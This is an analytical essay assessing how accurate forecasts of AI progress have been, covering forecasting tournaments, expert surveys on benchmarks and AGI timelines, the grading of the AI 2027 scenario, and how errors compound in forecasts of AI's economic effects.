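Those written forecasts were a small part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy.

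The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI outcomes: scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading comprehension test), and performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The lead time was about two years for the MATH and MMLU scores and about three for the Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
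|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' forecasts for MATH were too low from the start. In the opening round they gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering, but most of them had apparently not heard of it. They raised their forecasts in the final round, but still expected less progress than the experts, whose median forecast was 80%.

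The AI experts' better results in the tournament may partly reflect enthusiasm for their own subject in a period when it did well, rather than a better understanding of it. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but in climate technology this made their forecasts less accurate. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and climate experts expected 0.60 million. The outcome was 0.01 million. Climate experts were also more optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen, and again further from the truth.

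Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but no evidence that it beat the trend.

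These baselines did well because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. AI benchmark scores can change quickly, and a forecast of "no change" on MATH, for example, would have been badly wrong. The pooled result therefore doesn't show whether the forecasters had any skill at forecasting AI.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

People who follow AI closely produced the most accurate set of forecasts so far. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest collected forecasts of end-of-year scores on five AI benchmarks from 421 people, recruited mostly through its newsletter and social media. The table uses figures from Epoch AI, and the starting scores include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The last column shows how much smaller the median forecast's error was than the error of a "no change" forecast, as a share of the latter.

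| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 23% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

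On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that the model starts with, and 1 is the score of human experts.

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. Many forecasters also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The share of ranges that contained it was lowest on Cybench (70%) and highest on SWE-bench Verified (87%), and averaged 81%. That average is very close to the intended 80%, but the ranges all concern the same five outcomes.

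The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was also lucky, because two groups of respondents erred in opposite directions. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and o3 raised it to 24% while people were still answering. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual outcome among those who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The combined median was 40%. The later group also started from a score that OpenAI had measured itself. Epoch, whose tests settled the question, never measured more than about 19% for o3.

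Some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Others thought the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend.

Some of the outcomes are unreliable. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. Epoch doubted that faulty problems had held down scores on SWE-bench Verified, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% were faulty and models had between them solved 87%. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found more faults than Epoch had estimated.

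This group had a lead time of one year instead of two or three, which must have helped it do so much better than the tournament's forecasters. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Hypermind's forecasters did far worse on MATH with less than a year to go. In 2021, hardly anyone had tried to build models for MATH, so forecasters had little to extrapolate from. By the end of 2024, forecasters had years of benchmark results to learn from and had just seen from o3 what reasoning models could do.

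The respondents had also selected themselves. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such a group will look accurate in any year when AI advances quickly. But optimism about 2030 doesn't seem to have helped. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected them sooner, though the difference was well within the range of chance. The respondents more likely did well because they read an AI newsletter and knew the current scores, unlike the superforecasters who had missed Minerva. They were much less accurate about public concern and AI companies' revenue, where knowing the benchmarks was less useful.

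### Grading *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 forecasters in the 2025 survey. Each did worst on a benchmark where they had predicted faster progress than occurred.

Their scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. The group published it in April 2025, so its predictions for that year had lead times of up to nine months. In February 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, nine months of the scenario's progress would take about fourteen months.

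SWE-bench Verified was one of the slowest measures. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. For METR's 80% task horizon, the forecast's accuracy depends on which version is used. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the group's model, so that version was about right. But it was only 66% as fast as the curve in the group's published graph, which contained an error, so that version was much too fast.

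The overall figure depends on how one averages. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, and most of those were roughly on pace. Suppose, for illustration, that all seven were at 100% and the other eight, two in each of four categories, were at 50%. The average over all fifteen predictions would be 73%, but averaging within each of the five categories first, and then across categories, would give 60%.

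The real numbers follow much the same pattern. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, while averaging over categories gives 58% to 66%. The AI Futures Project prefers the category figure because it doesn't want computing power to count for almost half of the grade. That is sensible, since computing power is an input to AI progress and the scenario is mainly about what AI can do. The choice is also hardly self-serving, because it makes the group's own predictions look worse.

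In July 2026, the group raised its estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. The change is as large as the one from switching between the two kinds of mean in February, so a reader who sees only the headline numbers can't easily tell whether a change reflects new evidence or a different method.

Progress can also be slower than *AI 2027* described and still faster than almost everyone else expected. *AI 2027* described the course of events its forecasters thought most likely. When a forecaster thinks long delays are possible, the most likely date is earlier than the median date, so progress that falls behind the scenario may still be close to the forecasters' median.

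### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher now at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. In new forecasts made on 14 January 2026, her median for the longest 50% task horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance to a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40 hours.

Within weeks, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous best model. In early March, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Because the 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, she also relied on results from individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in at least some attempts.

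This is good evidence that her January median was too low, but her March verdict compares one forecast with another rather than with an outcome. METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so we may never know whether the right answer was 24 hours or 100.

Cotra had also chosen ten milestones outside software, two in each of five fields. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of reaching the easier one in each field in 2026 and about a 20% chance of reaching the harder one. The table shows their status on 13 August, as she judged it on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

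| Field | 80% milestone | Status | 20% milestone | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film like those at festivals | Not met |
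| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably met | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper good enough for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of milestones met gives only limited support for this. Her probabilities implied that about five would be met by the end of the year, four of the easier ones and one of the harder ones. By 13 August, 60% of the period had passed, so a steady pace would have produced three. Three had been met, or four if the mathematics paper is counted.

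Her conclusion therefore rests mostly on how far ahead of schedule the successes were, above all in mathematics. AI systems had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions that summer, and the paper is ambiguous only because some people doubted that the systems could explain their results well enough to publish. She thought progress in logistics and video was roughly on schedule.

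Two AI models, Fable and Sol, did much of the checking for Cotra, and their answers sometimes differed. Fable rated it likely that an AI had organized a children's party somewhere without anyone documenting it, but Sol did not, and Cotra agreed with Sol. She also warned that she had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. A list of hard-to-specify tasks might have made progress look slower.

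### The expert panel on 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year project to record their probability estimates. So far, the panel's short-range forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low.

In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

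This was a smaller failure of foresight than it sounds, as a reader's comment on the report explains. The test set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the experts' median forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. Before that, the four best models had solved only one each, and three different problems in total. The benchmark's makers also keep changing the problems, and the question will resolve on the best score that any model gets on any of these small sets, so one unusually easy set or one lucky run can permanently raise the outcome.

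In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% task horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The public's median was already too low, and the other two implied only about 10% more growth over the almost eight months left in the year.

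In the most recent grading, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), panel member Benjamin Todd scores his own forecasts alongside those of other groups. In August 2025, he forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. The best score was about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, though the two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch corrected many of the test problems in between. He did better on METR's 80% horizon, where his forecast of 6 hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October.

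The AI Digest group forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, which turned out to be right. About eight months after they answered, Todd had more recent data but forecast a lower score for a date a year later than theirs. He explains that he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a reasonable hedge, but it gives too low a forecast whenever the faster trend continues.

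### Whether forecasters underestimate AI

Todd concludes that almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Forecasts from the tournament, the panel and Hypermind were also too low for language and mathematics benchmarks.

Results were more mixed on the largest set of graded questions. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, with lead times from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. He found no overall bias in either direction, but forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers. When they were too optimistic, they were usually far off, with the outcome below their 10th percentile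 more often than between their 10th and 50th.

Prieto points out that some of these questions have little to do with AI. Several, for example, were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. That weakens his evidence against a general bias. However, an earlier analysis he cites covered 64 other resolved AI questions and found weak signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

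He also found that forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those less than a year ahead, but his test was too weak to show that error doesn't grow with lead time. If he measured lead time in days, as the size of his estimates suggests, his 95% interval is consistent with accuracy falling by about 0.7 points for each extra year. The forecasts' average score was itself only 0.7, on a scale where spreading the probability evenly over all the possible answers scores 0.

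Measuring forecast errors in benchmark points also makes underestimates look worse than overestimates, because the best score on a fixed test can only rise. With MATH at 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be too high by at most 5.8 points, but too low by as much as 87.3. Unbiased forecasters would therefore make some very large underestimates and only small overestimates, and their average error in points would make them look too cautious. Checking where each outcome falls in the forecaster's probability distribution avoids this problem. Prieto used this method and still found that benchmark forecasts were too low, so the way errors are measured doesn't fully explain the underestimates.

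**Correlated questions.** The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the four AI outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If these are the chances of results at least as good as the real ones, and if the four questions were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000, which is too small to put down to bad luck. But all four depend on how quickly language models improve. If the scores on the other three questions were certain to be this high in any world where AI won Olympiad gold, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The actual chance is somewhere between these two figures. The forecasters probably still underestimated AI progress, but their four errors are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

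The overestimates are also correlated. Three groups forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified for dates between mid-2025 and early 2026. The AI Digest respondents forecast 88%, *AI 2027* 85%, and Pimpale and colleagues 87%. All three were too high, but they were forecasts of the same test, so they shouldn't be counted as three independent errors.

**Choice of benchmarks.** Organizers tend to ask about new tests on which models still do badly, and these have the most room for a jump. Companies also work hard to raise their scores on well-known tests, which may do less for abilities that nobody measures. In Steinhardt's contest, the only benchmark on which progress was slower than forecast tested whether models could resist images made to fool them, and later exercises included no similar benchmark. If organizers had asked about reliability, or about a task like organizing a wedding, the record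 might contain more overestimates.

A forecaster who accepts the common view that forecasts underestimate AI progress might try to correct for it, for instance by doubling every predicted gain. On MATH in 2021, this would have raised the forecast from 12.7% to 18.5%, still far below the outcome of 50.3%. In the AI Digest survey, it would have improved the forecast for Cybench and made the other four worse. The FrontierMath forecast would have risen from 40% to 56%, against an outcome of 40.7%, and the SWE-bench Verified forecast would have exceeded 100%.

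## Capability forecasts a decade or more ahead

Most forecasts of human-level AI name dates in the 2030s or later, so nobody can score them yet. Human-level AI can arrive only once, and a single outcome will provide little evidence about the accuracy of a forecast of 50% by 2047. An arrival in 2030 would count against that forecast, but the same event would test thousands of people's forecasts, so their results would not be independent.

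Until the forecast dates arrive, we can check long-range forecasts indirectly by asking whether forecasts of closely related events are consistent with each other, why the predicted dates change from year to year, whether people who disagree are forecasting the same thing, and whether nearer milestones from the same surveys were reached when predicted.

### Every task or every occupation

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 estimated when machines would be able to do so for every *occupation*. Both groups were told to consider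 what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

The combined answers gave a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task by 2047 and at every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be about the same as the first or earlier, but it is 69 years later.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. They point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had also estimated when four specific jobs would be automated and named one they expected to be among the last, and thinking about the hardest job first may well have led them to give later dates.

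*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* offers a different reason, which is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's definition rules this out, but some respondents may have misread the question in the same way. Language models drafted most of the report, and its human authors reviewed it.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. Half of the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a certain probability, and the other half gave its probability by a certain year. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. Levermore (2023) quotes a similar result from the 2016 survey. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, but those asked for the probability in 40 years gave a median of 30%.

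The headline year also depends on how analysts combine the answers (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. If three researchers gave human-level AI a 95%, 40% and 15% chance of arriving by 2047, the average would be 50% and the median 40%. Averaging would therefore make 2047 the headline year, while taking the median would make it later.

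### How the dates have moved

The table shows the year by which each edition's combined forecast reached 50%. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

| Survey | Every task | Years away | Every occupation | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 |
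| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and summer 2022, when it was 2060. It then moved by 13 years in the next fourteen months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Anyone who relied on the 2060 date was therefore relying on a forecast that a year of news could change this much.

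This seems to have been a real change of view. The 2022 and 2023 questions were nearly the same. The 2023 survey covered six venues instead of two, but respondents from the new venues had similar opinions. Even the 2023 wording that produced later dates gave a shorter wait than the combined 2022 forecast.

The change was uneven. For the 32 narrower tasks in both editions, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The expected date for machines that can do everything moved 13 years earlier, which is impossible for a task expected within ten years. But the wait for those machines also shrank far more in proportion, by about a third, than the wait for most of the tasks. Respondents may have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of any particular ability.

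Comparisons with a survey from 2019 are much less safe. That survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), went back to people who had answered in 2016, which is a good way to detect changes of opinion, but it also changed the definition from every task to almost all economically relevant tasks. The last few tasks may be the hardest to automate, so adding "almost" could make the forecast date decades earlier. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns about the altered questions and definitions.

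In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters to estimate AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Their estimates rose only a little in those nine months, by an average of 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. Among all participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

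Dates from the AI Futures Project have changed for several reasons. Critics found mistakes in the *AI 2027* model, and fixing them made the dates later but provided little information about AI itself. By August 2026 there was new evidence, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put actual progress at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The update also clarified that the forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments or companies slow it down, capabilities that arrive late won't count against the forecasts.

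Grace and colleagues report that the median date for general AI on Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In July 2026, the site's list of questions showed October 2032 for what is probably the same question. People can join or leave a question at any time, so the median may shift because different people are forecasting, as well as because forecasters change their minds.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. But the methods are less independent than that suggests, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and people who build forecasting models all saw the same AI systems come out. If one group overreacted, the others probably did too.

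People have also long predicted that human-level AI is about twenty years away. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions for a 2012 study, and over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The date from the latest AI Impacts survey, 18 years away, falls in the same range. But the predicted wait in these surveys fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, whereas it would have stayed constant if respondents were just saying "twenty years" out of habit.

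The old failures are also a biased sample. Until human-level AI arrives, we can identify predictions that were too early but not ones that were too late.

### What the dates refer to

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel set a precise test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost at most five times as much as a person. The test is met when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

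In April and May 2026, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People who quote "2050" usually leave out that assumption. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. These figures are rough because they multiply medians from separate answers, but they are more accurate than ignoring the condition.

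| Forecast | When made | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
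| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | 2025 | A first general AI system | 2031 |

Differences in definition don't explain all of this. The AI Impacts question about tasks includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so it should be harder to satisfy than the panel's definition, yet its date is eight years earlier. The panel's requirements of a commercial product and a majority vote could account for some delay, but the two groups probably disagree. AI Impacts' respondents were not a sample of the whole field either. Portfolio reports that only 10% of those invited responded, and that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less at these venues.

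Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed. The poll defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is far too small to show what the field thinks. But since some researchers think AGI already exists and others expect it in the 2050s, they are unlikely to all mean the same thing by it.

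### Milestones that have come due

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, winning at StarCraft and writing simple Python code. Respondents gave the number of years until each would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In February 2023, Levermore judged that AI had met ten of the milestones. He estimated that the experts' median forecasts had implied about nine.

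He gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. Shifting every date later or sooner by a factor of 1.5 would have made the score worse, between 0.26 and 0.29, so the experts were about right on the overall pace.

The experts were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. A forecaster who gave all 32 milestones the same probability, 31%, would have scored about 0.215, almost exactly the experts' score. This baseline is demanding, because nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was the right number. Levermore's method also slightly worsened the experts' score, because he mostly rounded their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%.

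Levermore shuffled the dates among the milestones at random, got a score of 0.31, and took this as a sign that the experts had known which areas would progress fastest. But he reports only one shuffle, which scored worse than average. Applying his rounding to his table gives an average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles. The experts' ordering was therefore better than chance, but by a smaller margin than his comparison suggests.

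AI had met ten milestones, six of which had only a 10% chance under this rounding. Four of those six involved writing code, answering questions or explaining game play. AI had missed several milestones with about even odds, including StarCraft and laundry. Some of the grades are debatable, because the survey concerned what a well-funded lab *could* do within a year, and Levermore could check only what labs had publicly done. By the summer of 2026, the median dates for 28 of the 32 milestones had passed, so a new grading would be a much better test.

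The median forecasts now look worst in mathematics. In 2016, the median forecast was that AI would take 50 years, until 2066, to prove theorems good enough for top journals, with a 10% chance by 2026. In 2023, the medians were 22 years for such theorems and 27 years for a long-unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) mentions that an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, was announced in September 2026. If mathematicians accept the solution, it came 24 years before the median date of 2050.

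A much cruder forecast from 2020 did better. The computer scientist Christian Szegedy reasoned that since computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, they should overtake them at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that mathematicians took this for a joke because it extrapolated from two data points, and argues that it now looks conservative. We can learn little from this example, because people remember bold forecasts only when they turn out well.

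Fast progress in mathematics is also weak evidence about when machines will do *every* task better than people, because that date depends on the last task they master. Even if AI proves theorems decades early, machines won't have reached that point while robots still can't rewire an old house. Laundry and surgery are therefore more informative milestones for the 2042 forecast than mathematics.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. In May 2026, METR's longest measured time horizon at 80% success was 3 hours 6 minutes, 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. At METR's doubling times of 131 and 196 days, reaching eight hours would take another six to nine months. If AI reaches that level in early 2027, it would show that the experts had expected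 a slowdown that didn't happen, though it would not refute their date of 2050 for AGI.

### From near-term accuracy to the far future

If distant forecasts can't be scored, it is tempting to look at who forecasts the near term well and adopt their view of the far term. The argument needs several premises:

1. Some forecasters' better short-range results come from skill and not from luck.
2. The same skill helps with questions decades ahead.
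3. The more skilled forecasters hold different views of the far future from the less skilled.
4. Therefore, we should move towards the views of the more skilled.

The first premise is hard to establish for AI because one lucky guess about the pace of progress can improve a forecaster's results on many related questions.

It is also doubtful that skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term forecasting, because much of what helps in forecasting next year's benchmarks, such as knowing the current scores, hardly helps in forecasting 2050. Levermore looked for evidence that good short-term forecasters are also good long-term ones and found none for or against. In Tetlock's study, nuclear specialists as a group showed skill at 25 years, but this doesn't show that the people with the best five-year scores also had the best 25-year scores.

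The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a direct test of the third premise. Its participants forecast the answers to short-range questions and the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. Once 38 of the short-range questions had resolved, the researchers divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on those questions and compared the groups' median estimates of long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between accuracy and views on risk were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

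Following the most accurate forecasters in this tournament would not have led to any particular view of the next 75 years. Short-range accuracy may still be a useful guide to long-range accuracy, which nobody can measure before 2100. The researchers correlated short-range accuracy only with forecasters' opinions about the long term. Good forecasters might have real insight into the far future and still disagree about it if the evidence is thin enough.

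The test could also have missed a real relationship. Few of the 38 questions were about AI, and nearly all the participants were capable forecasters. Among groups such as superforecasters and experts, the most and least accurate differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. When skill varies so little, most of the ranking can be due to luck. If skill explained a tenth of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and views on risk would appear as about 0.13 (0.4 × √0.1). With 169 forecasters, chance alone regularly produces correlations of that size.

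On the AI questions alone, however, AI experts did better than superforecasters. They also gave a higher median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, 3% against 0.38%. Their better results are only a weak reason to side with them on extinction, because the results are few and related, and may reflect optimism about technology rather than skill.

The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

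### The case for using them anyway

Governments and companies can't wait until 2047 to decide what to build or whom to train. Even a plan that ignores AI amounts to a forecast that it won't matter much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares planning for AI with defence planning, where military planners prepare for an attack that is plausible and would do great harm without first agreeing on how likely it is.

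This is a good defence of thinking through scenarios, but it gives little reason to trust the numbers. In the 2023 survey, answers to the question about occupations put the chance of full automation by 2037 at 10%. Answers to the question about tasks put it at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so perhaps 30% by 2037. A precaution that is justified at a 5% chance is justified on either answer. But one that is justified only at 20% or more is justified on the tasks answer and not on the occupations answer, and no track record shows which answer is more reliable.

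Another defence is that forecasters might still give ranges that contain the right year as often as their stated probabilities imply, even though nobody can name the year itself. Adamczewski suggests reporting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 instead of a single median. The milestones from 2016 offer some support for this defence. By Levermore's estimates, about four of the 24 milestones with less than a 50% chance of happening by 2023 should have happened by then, and six did.

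That check covered narrow tasks at a lead time of about six years. Giving a wide range of years for human-level AI is more cautious than naming a single year, but nobody has tested whether the range is wide enough or centred in the right place. A 55-year range could also be consistent with almost anything that happens in the next two decades.

Planners can rely less on long-range forecasts by tying decisions to nearer events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends reassessing plans when AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks by themselves, or when they do more than half of AI research. Forecasts of such events have shorter lead times, and people can check them. This approach works only for precautions that planners can put in place after the event occurs. Building a power station or training a new generation of engineers takes years,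 so planners still need long-range forecasts for those.

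## Forecasts of revenue, adoption and productivity

A government that plans power stations or job training around AI is relying on a forecast of its effects, which depend on more than AI's abilities. A model that can do a task has no economic effect until firms adopt it. To raise output, it must then save them time or money that they use to produce more.

### How errors multiply along the chain

Suppose a forecaster makes four estimates about an invented economy in 2030. AI will be able to do 40% of the work. Firms will use it for half of that work, where it will save 30% of the time. Workers will put half of the saved time into producing more, and the rest will go on checking the AI's output or on nothing in particular. The forecast is the product of the four:

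0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 3% more output

| Link | Every link a fifth lower | Forecast | Every link a fifth higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can do | 32% | 40% | 48% |
| Share of it for which firms use AI | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Time saved | 24% | 30% | 36% |
| Saved time that becomes output | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| **Extra output** | 1.2% | 3% | 6.2% |

The results at the bottom of the table differ by a factor of five, although few people would call an error of a fifth at a single link a bad forecast. If the four errors were independent, some would cancel and the typical error in the result would be about 40%. But someone who is too enthusiastic about AI will probably overestimate all four.

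AI companies earn revenue when firms adopt their products, often before those firms know whether the products save time. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue can therefore be too low even when forecasts of their customers' productivity are too high.

### Short and broken records

A record of AI's effects starts only when somebody begins collecting it, because nobody can go back to 2023 and ask firms a question that surveys didn't ask at the time. Researchers can, however, measure capabilities later by running a new benchmark on old models. METR could still measure GPT-4's task horizon two years after the model's release.

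The main American record of AI adoption is a Census Bureau survey of businesses, run every two weeks. The bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) gave an early figure. In November 2025, the bureau changed its question from use in "producing goods or services" to use in "any of its business functions", which includes marketing and administration. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* shows that measured adoption promptly rose from about 10% to 17%. The new wording would have turned a forecast of 12% for the end of 2025 from an overestimate into an underestimate.

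Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall at the largest firms. The old survey question ended that month, so there are no comparable later answers to show whether this was the start of a decline or just noise.

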